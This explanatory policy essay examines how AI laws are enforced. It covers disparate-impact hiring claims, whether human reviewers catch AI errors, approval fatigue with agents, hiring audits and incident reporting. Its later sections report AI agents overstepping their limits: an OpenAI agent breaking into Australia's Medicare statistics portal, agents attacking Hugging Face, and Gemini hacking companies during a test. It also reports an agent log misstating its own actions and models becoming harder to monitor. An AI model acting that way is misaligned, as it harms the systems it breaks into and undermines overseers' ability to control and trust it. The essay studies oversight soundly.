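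Say half of the 2,000 applicants were women, and 110 of them passed the screening, compared with 190 of the men. Women passed at a rate of 11% and men at 19%, so the women's rate was 58% of the men's. Under a rule of thumb that federal agencies adopted in 1978, a ratio below 80% suggests a disparate impact. Chance alone would produce a gap this large less than one time in a million. Inés must also show that the tool caused the gap, and not, for example, that the women had fewer of the required qualifications.

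The employer must then prove that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity. A sales figure from the provider, such as 94% agreement with experienced recruiters, isn't enough, because it shows only that the tool imitates recruiters well, and they may share its bias against employment gaps. The firm needs evidence that people with higher scores make better schedulers.

Even if the firm has that evidence, Inés can win by showing that it refused to adopt an equally effective alternative with less impact on women. For example, the provider might have tested a version that ignored employment gaps and picked good schedulers just as reliably, while passing 140 women and 160 men.

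| What someone must prove | Who must prove it | Who holds the facts |
|---|---|---|
| The firm used a particular practice, here a score with a pass mark of 60 | Inés | Employer |
| Women passed much less often than men | Inés | Employer, and perhaps the provider |
| The tool caused the difference | Inés | Mostly the provider |
| The scores predict how well people do the job | Employer | Provider's studies; employer's staff records |
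| An equally good alternative would harm fewer women | Inés | Provider |

Inés knows almost none of this. She doesn't even know whether the gap lowered her score by two points, which would have made no difference, or by nine, which would have kept her at 54 instead of 63.

### Evidence that nobody has to keep

Critics of this view object that existing law can't be enforced without records and disclosure that it doesn't require. Selbst and Venkatasubramanian argue more moderately that, whether or not generative AI needs new laws, enforcing the laws "will require new tools".

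Defenders of existing law can reply that courts routinely make unwilling companies hand over evidence. Once Inés's lawsuit gets past its first stage, she can demand the firm's records and obtain a subpoena for the provider's, even if she hasn't sued the provider. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the federal agency that enforces Title VII, can also subpoena documents, and one of its commissioners can open a case without waiting for a victim to complain. Federal rules already require employers to keep applications and other hiring records for a year and, once somebody files a charge, to keep the relevant ones until the case ends.

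These powers are strong for someone who already suspects a wrong, but Inés has only a rejection email. She has 180 days to file a charge, or 300 in states with their own enforcement agency, and if she later sues, her complaint must contain enough facts to make discrimination plausible. She is unlikely to get that far without knowing that software scored her. A commissioner could act for her, but would need some reason to single out this logistics firm.

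A court also can't order a company to hand over a record that never existed. The one-year rule covers records the employer makes or keeps. If the tool displays a score and discards the calculation behind it, the employer must keep Inés's score of 54 but has no record of how the tool produced it. An expert could run her application through the tool again if the company still has the same version.

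Enforcement also depends on officials' willingness to enforce the law. In April 2025 Trump ordered federal agencies to give disparate-impact cases low priority, and his December order criticised Colorado's law partly because it covers differential "impact" on protected groups. The administration tells states to rely on existing law, but it has stopped pressing disparate-impact claims, the part of that law Inés needs most. She can still bring her own lawsuit at her own expense.

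A short rule would fix much of this. Employers would have to tell applicants that software scores them, and providers would have to keep each score, its inputs and the version of the tool used for at least a year. The rule would not regulate model development and would cost far less than an impact assessment. Narayanan and Kapoor's support for transparency suggests they would favor it, and Thierer could accept it as a federal requirement without giving up his main argument. He would be less likely to accept it from fifty states, although for now the states are more likely than Congress to pass it.

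## Can human reviewers catch an AI system's errors?

Better records would show how the tool scored Inés, but the logistics firm could still say that a recruiter checked the score before rejecting her. Many laws accept such a check as protection against faulty software. Green surveyed 41 documents that call for human oversight of government algorithms, most of them laws, bills or official guidance, and sorted them by what they require.

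Twenty laws restrict decisions made "solely" by software. The best known is Article 22 of the GDPR. Read literally, such a rule stops applying as soon as a person has any part in the decision, so an agency can avoid it by having a clerk approve everything. Many of these laws also let people ask for a human to reconsider an automated decision, but by then the decision has already gone against them, and they may not know they can ask.

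Another 14 documents emphasise human discretion. Canada, for example, requires a person to make the final decision when a federal agency uses software in high-impact cases. The remaining seven call for "meaningful" human input, as a Washington State law does for facial recognition. None defines "meaningful" precisely, though they suggest that reviewers must be able to overrule the software, understand how it works and weigh other information.

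Green concluded from earlier research that people can't reliably catch an AI system's errors. One obstacle is automation bias, in which people overlook a problem because the software raised no alarm, or follow its advice despite contrary evidence. Police in London, for instance, judged facial recognition matches to be correct three times as often as they were. American judges tend to make a different mistake. When software recommends releasing defendants before trial, judges often overrule it and detain them, and they are often harsher on Black defendants than on white ones with the same score. People who can override software therefore don't necessarily do so in the right cases.

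Reviewing the software's predictions is also hard in itself. An agency usually buys software because it predicts better than the staff, then asks the same staff to spot its mistakes. Green takes this point from the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, who described the "ironies of automation" in 1983.

If reviewers can't do what the rules require, the rules can make matters worse. In Green's view, they reassure the public about software that agencies shouldn't be using, and they shift the blame for its errors to junior staff. After Detroit police arrested a Black man because of a clearly incorrect facial recognition match, the police chief blamed "sloppy, sloppy investigative work", and the companies behind the system also blamed its users. Yet the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. The detective should have investigated further, but the people who chose to rely on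 such a system bore more responsibility. Better reviewers wouldn't fully solve this problem, since leaders could still blame them when something went wrong. Green therefore wants agencies to get public approval before using an algorithm.

### Two experiments on hiring

Much of the research that Green reviewed concerned courts and police. Two later experiments tested hiring decisions.

Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested 1,411 hiring and banking professionals in Italy and Germany for *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (2024). First, 528 members of the public played the applicants. They added up numbers for five minutes, as a stand-in for a job, and decided how much of a loan to repay. The researchers then trained software to predict who would do well. One version used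 gender and nationality and strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. A "fair" version left both out.

Each professional chose between two applicants 12 times, either alone or with advice from one version of the software. The researchers told those who got the discriminatory version that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. They also paid the professionals according to how well one of their chosen applicants had done.

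The professionals followed the fair and discriminatory versions equally often, but didn't follow either very closely. Even when the software graded one applicant two points higher than the other, they picked that applicant only about 55% of the time. Gaudeul and colleagues call this *algorithm aversion*, a reluctance to take a machine's advice, and contrast it with automation bias. But the advice still affected whom they chose. Professionals without software somewhat favoured women. With the fair version this preference disappeared, and with the discriminatory version they favoured men. The fair version didn't remove their preference for Germans. The Commission's summary, EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), concludes that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination.

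Adding up numbers is a poor substitute for a real job, and the professionals saw six facts about each applicant instead of a CV. The experiment also does not show whether they would catch a plain mistake, such as a misread qualification. The discriminatory hiring software was slightly more accurate on the researchers' data, at 91% against 85% for the fair version. Most professionals would have earned more by following either version than by using their own judgment, so they had a financial reason not to resist the discrimination. Real recruiters may face a similar conflict. In follow-up interviews with 13 of the participants, the professionals put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness.

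Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, found that people followed biased advice much more closely. They recruited 575 people online in the United States, 528 of whom provided usable data, and analysed 1,526 scenarios covering 16 occupations. In each scenario, a participant had four minutes to read five CVs and pick three candidates. Four of the candidates were similarly qualified men, two of them white and two Black, Asian or Hispanic. The fifth was clearly unqualified and was included to check that participants were paying attention.

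Participants chose white and non-white candidates at similar rates when they saw no recommendations or neutral ones. When the simulated AI recommended only white candidates for high-status jobs, 90% of the shortlists had a white majority, compared with 9% when it recommended only non-white candidates. Participants' choices also closely matched the AI's recommendations when its biases were milder and modelled on those of real language models. Even people who thought the recommendations were poor changed their choices after seeing them.

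The 90% figure comes from the tests with the most extreme bias, and the participants weren't professional recruiters. The four serious candidates were also about equally good, so someone could reasonably let the software break the tie. Such choices look biased only when a researcher adds up hundreds of them. The software never recommended the unqualified candidate, so Wilson and colleagues didn't test whether people would accept obviously bad advice. Their result is still worrying for applicants like Inés, because the participants had about a minute for each serious candidate, while the recruiter in her case has less than nine seconds.

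The professionals in Europe ignored much of the software's advice, while the Americans followed it almost exactly. The Europeans had money at stake and had been warned about discrimination, which may explain some of the difference, but nobody has directly compared the two designs. But in both experiments, biased software led people to make biased choices they wouldn't have made without it.

### Staff who overrode a faulty score

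The best evidence in favour of human review comes from a technical fault at Allegheny County, Pennsylvania's hotline for reports of child abuse and neglect. Hotline staff decide which reports to investigate, and in August 2016 the county gave them a tool that scores each family's risk from 1 to 20. The tool marks the most serious cases as mandatory investigations, which staff can decline only with a supervisor's approval. Officials later discovered that the fault had been feeding the tool some wrong data, so staff had sometimes seen the wrong score.

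In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the scores and examined decisions on 11,802 reports. Staff investigated 66% of the cases marked as mandatory, but only 57% of those the tool had marked by mistake. They did better when the tool understated the risk. Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, staff investigated almost 60% of those whose true score was higher and about 30% of the rest. They also seem to have picked the right cases to investigate. More than half of the investigations into understated cases led the county to offer services to the family, compared with 15% of the other investigations in that range.

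These were trained people making real decisions, so the evidence is more relevant than another online experiment. But a "wrong" score here means one the tool miscalculated. Even a correctly calculated score is only a prediction, and some children with low scores come to harm. And more than half of the families the tool marked by mistake were still investigated.

De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that the staff did so well because they could open the county's original records, which didn't contain the fault, and had time to look. Another possible reason is that the staff had done the job before the tool arrived, so they knew how to judge a case without it. The researchers wonder whether people hired later would do as well. Inés's recruiter has the CV, but she doesn't have time to read it properly and can't tell that the score of 54 reflects a gap in employment.

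### How good a reviewer has to be

Reviewers sometimes fail to correct an AI system's wrong advice and sometimes override advice that was right, as Walter (2023) points out in *Human Oversight Done Right*, a policy brief from the German research institute ZEW. Whether review helps depends on how often each happens.

Take a system that answers yes or no. Let *e* be the share of its answers that are wrong, *c* the share of wrong answers that the reviewer catches, and *f* the share of right answers that she wrongly overrides. Review removes *e* × *c* errors per answer and adds (1 − *e*) × *f* new ones. It therefore reduces errors only if

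*e* × *c* > (1 − *e*) × *f*.

Suppose that 100 of 1,000 answers are wrong, and the reviewer catches 40% of them. She corrects 40 and leaves 60. If she also overrides 10% of the 900 right answers, she creates 90 new errors. The total is now 150, compared with 100 without her review. At that catch rate, she would have to override fewer than 4.4% of the right answers to reduce the total number of errors.

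The same reviewer can be useful or harmful depending on the system she checks:

| Wrong answers before review, per 1,000 | Errors she misses | Errors she adds | Errors after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6 | 99 | 105 |
| 100 | 60 | 90 | 150 |
| 200 | 120 | 80 | 200 |
| 500 | 300 | 50 | 350 |

As software gets more accurate, a reviewer has to become much more careful about overriding it, which is a numerical example of Bainbridge's irony. Review is most useful where a system is often wrong, as with the county that wanted to suspend housing benefit for 2,000 households, of which 1,720 were honest. Caseworkers with the same catch and override rates would clear 688 honest households and only 28 fraudulent ones. A law that requires review of every output doesn't distinguish between accurate systems and ones that are often wrong.

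The formula counts all errors equally, which is often wrong. If the recruiter checks only rejections, a wrongful override means the firm interviews somebody unsuitable, while a missed error may cost a good applicant the job. In the example with 150 errors, review would still be worthwhile if a missed error were more than 2.25 times as bad as a wrongful override. The employer has little reason to give missed errors that much weight, since it pays for the extra interviews, while a missed error harms the applicant.

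The formula also assumes that the right answer is known. In Allegheny County, staff declined to investigate 34% of the mandatory cases, including 43% of those that the tool had marked by mistake. Assuming the corrected scores were always right, these overrides reduced errors only if at least about 40% of the mandatory cases were mistakes. But the county wanted staff to consider things that the score left out, such as what the caller said, so some overrides of a correct score were probably good decisions. Green mentions the Allegheny study as an exception to the general pattern. The formula shows that the study is easier to reconcile with that pattern than it seems, because a reviewer can catch many errors and still do more harm than good.

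### Training, explanations and time

Employers can try to make reviewers better at catching errors, but the studies that Green cites found that automation bias persists even after training and explicit instructions to check the system. Wilson and colleagues had some participants take a test of unconscious racial associations before looking at CVs. Those participants were up to 13% more likely to choose candidates who went against racial stereotypes, but none of the individual comparisons was statistically significant, so employers shouldn't count on the effect.

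Explanations don't always help reviewers catch an AI system's errors. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises earlier experiments in which explanations made people rely on AI too much, and others in which they helped because checking the AI's answer was easier than doing the task from scratch. For example, if a hiring tool's explanation is that an applicant has no forklift licence, a recruiter can check the CV within seconds, but she can't check an explanation that only shows "employment history" lowering the score by nine points. Walter describes an experiment in which a simple explanation helped more people notice that an algorithm was biased, but didn't improve their decisions on average. Feedback on the outcomes of their past decisions helped with both. Employers can seldom give recruiters this feedback, because they never find out how the applicants they rejected would have done.

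Another method is to have reviewers decide before they see the software's advice. *Trusting the Tool* lists this among the measures that reduce over-reliance, and Green also considers it promising. But the recruiter would then have to judge every application herself, which is the work the firm bought the tool to avoid.

Lack of time is a similar problem. Earlier research that De-Arteaga and colleagues review suggests that time pressure makes people rely more on software, and that they rely on it less when they must answer for their decisions. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also says that automation bias seems to vary with the task, the interface and accountability. Reviewing each of the 1,700 rejections for two minutes would take the recruiter almost 57 hours instead of four. She could use her four hours to review a random sample of 120. That might reveal that the tool penalises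 carers, but it would not help the other 1,580 people unless the firm then fixed the tool and scored them again.

### Agents that take many actions

A hiring tool gives one score per applicant, while an AI agent may take hundreds of actions to finish one task, such as opening files, running programs and sending messages. If each action has a 1% chance of being wrong and the errors are independent, an agent that takes 100 actions has a 63% chance of making at least one error. A reviewer who checked every action before it ran and caught 40% of the errors would reduce the chance of an uncaught error to 45%. If she also stopped 10% of the correct actions, she would interrupt the agent unnecessarily about ten times per task. These figures assume that her attention doesn't decline over the hundred requests.

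In practice, a user who is asked to approve an AI agent's actions probably won't catch its errors. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), both Anthropic and the AI company Perplexity have named "approval fatigue" as a core weakness of this kind of oversight, because users who see many requests start to approve them without looking. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) adds that users have to supervise the agent while pursuing their own goals. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of problems involving agents and users' files. User review contributed to 105 of them, and in 80 of these the user had let the agent proceed without asking, often because the alternative was hundreds of requests per session. In 31 cases, the request didn't make clear what the user was approving. For example, a short command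 to run a setup script looks routine, but the script can do almost anything.

Users who do check an agent's work still miss many errors. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people complete programming tasks with a coding agent. Participants readily noticed faults in the agent's code that made an automatic check fail, but when faulty code passed the checks, they often missed the fault while feeling confident. In an earlier round of interviews, one user said, "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless."

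Better displays may not solve this. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) studied an agent that operates a web browser. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Participants could inspect every step, but 10 of 12 attempts ended with a wrong answer. The researchers designed a new display that helped people find errors faster but didn't make their final judgments meaningfully more accurate. People were also more confident in the agent's answers when they had missed an error. Each of the three studies had only 12 participants, so the results are tentative. Newer agents may also make fewer mistakes, though rarer mistakes are harder to watch for.

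In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) argue that people should do more of the oversight before the agent starts. They describe a research-group leader whose agent answers dozens of messages an hour. If she approves every reply, she might as well write them herself. But if she looks only at overall patterns, she may notice a problem too late. For example, the agent declines some meetings because her calendar is full. Over a week, most of the people it turns away are students who need supervision, because students tend to ask at short notice. She would never have chosen this outcome, even though each refusal would have looked reasonable to her.

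Baum and colleagues would have her write down in advance what the agent is for, what it may and may not do, which considerations it should weigh, and when it must hand a decision back to her. For instance, she could tell it that students take priority over journalists, that it may never send out an unpublished manuscript, and that it must ask her before refusing the same student twice. She later reads the records of its actions and revises her instructions. She still reviews actions as they happen if they meet conditions she has set.

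This could make review manageable. Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions, of which five are seriously wrong. If the reviewer's conditions flag four of these and 2% of the harmless ones, she has about 24 requests to consider instead of 1,000, few enough to give each some thought. One in six of them is a serious error. The fifth serious error still gets through, so the method depends on how well she can foresee what might go wrong.

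Planning in advance also affects who has to answer for the agent. Baum and colleagues argue that the group leader owes the student an explanation even if the leader couldn't have foreseen the problem, because she had the chance to take precautions. She deserves blame only if she can neither justify nor excuse what happened. If she gave good instructions and the agent ignored them, its provider must also answer. This is close to accountability in Bovens's sense, although a moral duty to explain doesn't by itself give the student someone to enforce it.

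The proposal is a philosophical argument, and nobody has yet shown that it works. Baum and colleagues concede that written instructions and regular inspections could become "oversight theatre", which looks like control but changes nothing. They also leave open how people would write such instructions in practice, and how many records an inspector can read before her attention fades. Reading records is a kind of review, so it has the same weaknesses, and the records may be false. In the study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, one participant ordering a pizza believed the agent's log, which listed three items added to the cart when the cart contained only two.

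Baum and colleagues conclude from such failures that if a high-risk agent can't reliably follow instructions of this kind and leave records that people can check, nobody should deploy it yet. Human assistants can also misunderstand instructions and misreport their work, but a manager can ask an assistant whether she has understood and correct her in conversation. Baum and colleagues doubt that talking to an agent has the same lasting effect on what it does.

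### Testing reviewers at work

Very little of this evidence comes from ordinary workplaces. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) observes that most research on oversight either uses artificial checking tasks or is purely conceptual. The Allegheny study is an exception only because a fault happened to occur and the county was open about it.

Before the EU adopted the AI Act, Walter proposed that the law require a test of human oversight for every high-risk use. At a minimum, the test would compare the results of human-reviewed decisions with those the software would have produced alone. Walter says that Green wants to abandon human oversight, but Green, like Walter, opposes abandoning it and asks for tests before use. An article in The Parliament Magazine went further and called for randomised trials as part of the conformity assessment. It said that nobody should use a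 system in its current form if reviewers couldn't prevent its biases.

The final Act doesn't require such trials. Article 14 requires providers to make oversight possible, but it sets no minimum for how many errors the overseers must catch. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) turns Article 14 into questions for companies, including how they record overrides. Such records are useful for tracking how often recruiters disagree with the software, but they don't show how often the recruiters are right.

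To test Inés's screening tool properly, the employer could have a panel of experienced recruiters read several hundred old applications in full, without seeing the scores, and decide who deserved an interview. It would then mix these applications into its recruiters' normal work, some with correct scores and some with wrong ones, without saying which they are. The recruiters would work at their usual speed. Airports run a similar test by inserting images of weapons into X-rays of real luggage to see whether staff notice them.

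The test has to be fairly large. If recruiters catch 40% of 20 wrong scores, the margin of error is about 21 percentage points, so the result is nearly useless. With 200 wrong scores, the margin falls to about 7 points. The employer would need even more correct scores, because a difference of a few points in the rate of wrongful overrides can determine whether review does any good. The panel could also share the tool's bias against gaps in employment. The employer could guard against this by including pairs of applications that are identical except for the gap.

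Small employers can't run a study like this for every product they buy. The provider could run it at several customers' offices and publish the conditions under which reviewers did well, including how many applications they checked per hour. An employer would then need its own test only if it departed from those conditions, for example by giving its recruiters far less time. Somebody would also have to repeat the test occasionally, since people check less carefully after months without a visible mistake. *VITAL* (2026), a framework for AI agents in drug development, also treats human review as a control that needs testing like any other part of the process.

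Walter thinks the law shouldn't rely on reviewers where they fail. A regulator could then require a better tool or forbid that use of AI, and would have less reason to accept the firm's reply that a recruiter had checked the score. The results could also be more specific than a pass or a fail. If recruiters did more harm than good with nine seconds per application but did well with two minutes, the regulator could require two minutes.

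## Do audits and incident reports expose what goes wrong?

A regulator could rely on a test of recruiters only if it trusted whoever ran the test, and the employer has an interest in a good result. Many laws therefore call for an independent audit, and other laws require companies to report incidents to an authority. Lawmakers hope these audits and reports will reveal facts that only the company knows.

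### What an auditor can see

Suppose an auditor wants to know whether Inés's screening tool penalises carers, but has only the access that any applicant has. The auditor can submit 200 pairs of invented applications, identical except that one in each pair has a two-year gap in employment. If 30 of the applications without a gap lead to an interview and only 12 of those with a gap do, that is good evidence that the firm penalises gaps. But the auditor can't tell whether the software or the recruiter is responsible, or how many real applicants have missed interviews because of a gap.

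She would learn much more from the firm's internal records, which contain the real scores, the pass mark, and how often the recruiter overrode the tool. She could use them to work out that women passed at 58% of the men's rate. She might suspect that employment gaps explain the difference, but the men's and women's applications probably differ in other ways too.

To find the cause, she needs the tool and its training data. She could then rescore all 2,000 applications with the gaps removed and check how many past hires had gaps. She could also ask the provider to train a version that ignores gaps. If that version picked good schedulers equally well, she would have found the alternative that Inés must prove in an American court. She still couldn't examine everything, because the tool runs on another company's language model, and the provider probably can't see how that model was trained either.

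Laws often don't specify how much access auditors get. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) notes that the meaning of "audit" is often vague for AI systems. New York City has the best-known audit requirement, which covers hiring software. According to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), the city's rules let the auditor decide how to access the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. But the auditor can't examine what the software's provider won't show her, and the employer who hires her usually has no access to the provider's model or training data either. The Illinois law on frontier developers will give auditors access to internal documents, but no clear right to test the model.

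### Who pays the auditor

In both New York City and Illinois, the company being audited chooses and pays the auditor. Illinois bans fees that depend on the result, but a developer can still hire a more agreeable auditor the following year, and auditors know this.

The best evidence on this problem comes from a two-year experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, published in 2013 by the economist Esther Duflo and colleagues. Under the usual system, industrial plants had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution, and these auditors tended to report emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was typically higher. For some plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and sent other inspectors to repeat some of the measurements. These auditors reported much more truthfully, and the plants they audited went on to pollute less.

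The researchers changed several things together, so the experiment doesn't show how much the source of the money alone mattered. It's also easier to recheck a pollution reading than an opinion about whether a hiring tool is fair. Still, a regulator could assign AI auditors and pay them from a levy on the industry. New York already charges large frontier developers for the office that registers them.

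### New York City's hiring audits

Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023, was the first law to require bias audits of commercial hiring software. An employer that uses a covered tool must have it independently audited every year, post the results on its website and notify applicants. The auditor calculates *impact ratios*, each group's success rate divided by that of the most successful group, for sex, race and combinations of the two. The law doesn't stop an employer from using a tool with very low ratios, although other discrimination laws might.

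For a tool that gives scores, the city's rules count everyone above the median score as successful, which can hide unequal results at a higher pass mark. In Inés's case, 1,000 of the 2,000 applicants would score above the median, but only 300 passed. If 470 of those 1,000 were women and 530 were men, the audit would report a ratio of 0.89, although women passed at only 58% of the men's rate. Employers can also pool their data with other firms that use the same tool, which can hide one firm's bad results. The audit also wouldn't show how carers fared, because it covers only sex and race.

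The first large study of the law found few audits. In *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers in October and November 2023. The students acted like keen job seekers and spent up to 30 minutes on each employer. They and the researchers found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York City, 14 had posted an audit and 12 had posted a notice.

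Nobody can know whether about 95% of these employers were breaking the law. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's. Each employer decides whether this describes its own hiring, and the law offers no formal way to challenge that decision. Inés's firm could say that its recruiter reads the whole CV and treats the score as one consideration among several. A dubious claim about human review could therefore excuse the firm from the audit as well. Another employer with the same tool might admit that it relies on the score and then have to publish everything.

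Wright and colleagues list seven possible reasons for an employer's silence. It may not use such a tool, may not know about the law, or may have decided that the law doesn't apply to its tool. It may still be looking for an auditor. It may have an audit but be withholding it, may have posted it where nobody can find it, or may notify applicants by email instead of on its website. Some of these are breaches and others are legal, but outsiders can't tell which is which, a ​problem the researchers call *null compliance*. If only 14 of the 267 employers with jobs in the city used covered tools, all those required to post an audit did so. If half used them, only about one in ten did.

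The researchers also wrote to the employers, and 23 of the 26 that replied said the law didn't apply to them. Another said it had stopped using these tools for jobs in New York City, so the law has changed at least one company's behaviour, though it is unclear whether applicants are better off with its human recruiters. The sample was mostly firms that hire Cornell University graduates. The students also didn't submit applications, so they would have missed any notice sent only to applicants.

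The published results look suspiciously good. Of the 386 impact ratios in the reports, only nine were below 0.8, the rule-of-thumb threshold for possible discrimination. Yet auditors interviewed for a companion study thought many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below it. Several had clients who paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to post it. Employers have a clear motive to hide bad audits, though this doesn't prove that they do. A missing audit could cost up to $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year, if the city noticed, while a published ratio of 0.6 could help rejected applicants bring a much more expensive lawsuit.

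The New York State Comptroller reviewed two years of enforcement of New York City's AI hiring law and in December 2025 called it "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The city's consumer and worker protection department had found one problem in 32 companies' published audits, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential violations in the same set. The department relied mainly on complaints, but 75% of the test calls that the comptroller's staff made to the city's hotline never reached the department. One test caller was told to complain to the employer, Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*.

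The 32 companies came from lists of employers that had already published audits, including the list from the Cornell study. The city was therefore checking the most open companies, and the potential violations were among them. Neither review provided much information about employers that had published nothing.

The department agreed to adopt ten of the comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It will route complaints properly and ask the city's technology office for help in reading audits. It refused to set up a process for finding violations that nobody has complained about, which leaves out applicants who don't know that software scored them. Wright and colleagues thought the law gave the department no power to investigate on its own initiative, but the comptroller concluded that it did. The department itself cited a lack of resources, which suggests that the law wasn't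 the main obstacle.

The comptroller's findings offer some support for publishing audits, because a more careful reader found signs of trouble in the documents. Wright and colleagues would apply the law to any tool that ranks or scores applicants, whatever the employer says about how it uses the results, and have employers file their audits in one public place in a standard format. The public could then learn much more from a missing audit than it can now.

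### The Medicare portal breach

A lack of incident reports from a company is just as ambiguous. Perhaps nothing went wrong, perhaps nobody at the company noticed, or perhaps its lawyers decided that an event didn't meet the legal definition of an incident. A breach in Australia in 2026 shows how long it can take an authority to learn of an incident.

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the breach from emails and text messages that the government released to parliament. Before dawn on 19 June, an AI agent inside OpenAI was researching medical spending without the usual safeguards of the company's public models. It tried and failed to get non-public data from a government health institute, then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved both public and non-public data. OpenAI later said it had found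 no evidence that the agent reached patients' records, personal information or passwords.

OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach internally by 12 August, after searching through "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". On 10 September it emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, at an address meant for security tips from the public. The agency's staff opened the email almost 36 hours later. The news reached the prime minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator nine days after OpenAI sent the email.

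OpenAI took up to 54 days to discover the breach and at least another 29 to tell the agency. Emailing the agency sooner could have shortened only the second delay. An auditor who could test only OpenAI's public models wouldn't have helped discover the breach sooner, because the evidence was in an internal agent's records.

OpenAI apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) and admitted that its models had accessed government websites without authorisation. White's *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach* reports that the company's strategy chief, Jason Kwon, also apologised to members of parliament. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident* calls both the timing and the method of the delayed disclosure "inadequate", but also finds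 that the government's own procedures weren't designed for such an event.

### Would a deadline have helped?

OpenAI would have missed California's 15-day deadline, and the 72-hour deadlines that New York and Illinois will set, by at least two weeks if they had run from 12 August. But each deadline applies only if that state's law covers the event.

| Law | Latest date for a report, counting from 12 August | Would it have covered the breach? |
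|---|---|---|
| California | 27 August | Probably not, since nobody was hurt |
| New York and Illinois, had they been in force | 15 August | Probably not; nearly the same definition |
| EU, under the Code of Practice | 14 to 27 August, depending on the harm | Unclear |
| *OpenAI's actual email* | *10 September* | |

Fischer and Presta (2026) conclude in *AI Goes Off Script* that no AI system's escape so far has clearly met the American states' definition. An agent reading some files on a statistics server falls far short of the catastrophes those laws address. Deceiving the developer can also meet the definition, but nothing in the published timeline suggests that the agent did so.

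The European position is harder to work out. Lawyers disagree even about the better-known case from July, in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, published by Lawfare, Bastians and Herbosch (2026) argue that OpenAI had to report it, though it might not have to report similar incidents in future. Fischer and Presta think the Act arguably didn't require a report, because the attack caused no injury, serious property damage or disruption of critical infrastructure, and the Commission's broader guidelines aren't binding. The Medicare case is even less clear, because the victim was outside Europe and the agent was internal.

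Even a timely report under these laws would have gone to officials in California, New York, Illinois or Brussels. Services Australia, which needed to fix a security hole in its server, would have depended on one of them to pass the report on. Victims are usually best placed to limit the damage, so a reporting law should also require the developer to tell them.

Australia now plans a law of its own. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that a new regulator could impose "significant penalties" on AI companies that don't rapidly notify the government of cybersecurity incidents or that refuse independent checks of their models. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the breach "completely unacceptable" but accepted that its direct effects were minor. A duty to report any unauthorised access, whatever the damage, would have covered it.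 Officials would also receive many more reports of trivial events, however, and might struggle to keep up, given that Services Australia took a day and a half to open one email.

Even with better definitions, a short deadline normally runs only from the moment the company discovers the incident, so it never begins for a company that never searches its old records. If OpenAI had waited until December to look, it could have reported the Medicare breach nearly six months after the event and still met a 72-hour deadline.

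### Nineteen published cases

Fortune reported that by 16 October 2026 OpenAI had disclosed 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June. The agents may have behaved worst in those months, or OpenAI may just have searched those months most thoroughly. Nobody outside the company can calculate a rate of misconduct from these cases without knowing how many runs OpenAI examined and how good its search was at finding misconduct.

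The number of published cases is also no use for ranking companies by safety, because the company that searched hardest for cases and hid the fewest would look worst. Fischer and Presta describe a case in which Google's Gemini hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's test. Google waited nearly two months to tell the public, and did so only when *The Wall Street Journal* asked for comment. Anthropic has published a report on its own agents' escapes.

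Disclosure may also bring legal trouble, as it can for New York employers that post a bad audit. California sued OpenAI on 16 November over the agent incidents and the company's public statements about safety, according to *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026). The state might well have sued without OpenAI's disclosures, since some of the victims knew what had happened. Other companies' lawyers may still advise them to publish less.

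Official figures would be better than a company's own list, but there are hardly any. California has required incident reports since January 2026 but doesn't appear to have published a count. Its law provides for an anonymised yearly summary starting in 2027. Very few reports in that summary could mean that frontier developers are careful, or that almost nothing they do wrong fits the law's definition of a reportable incident.

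### The European Commission asks questions

In Europe, a report has at least led to an investigation. Fischer and Presta write that OpenAI told the Commission's AI Office about the Hugging Face attack, and that the office judged the account insufficient and began to investigate. By late November the Commission had sent further questions to both OpenAI and Anthropic. According to a spokesperson cited by Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, the Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessments, security and safety practices in response. It also asked about reports that the newest models are becoming harder to monitor.

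An authority with a working reporting system should already have a fair idea of how many incidents there are, so the question about their number suggests that a working system is lacking.

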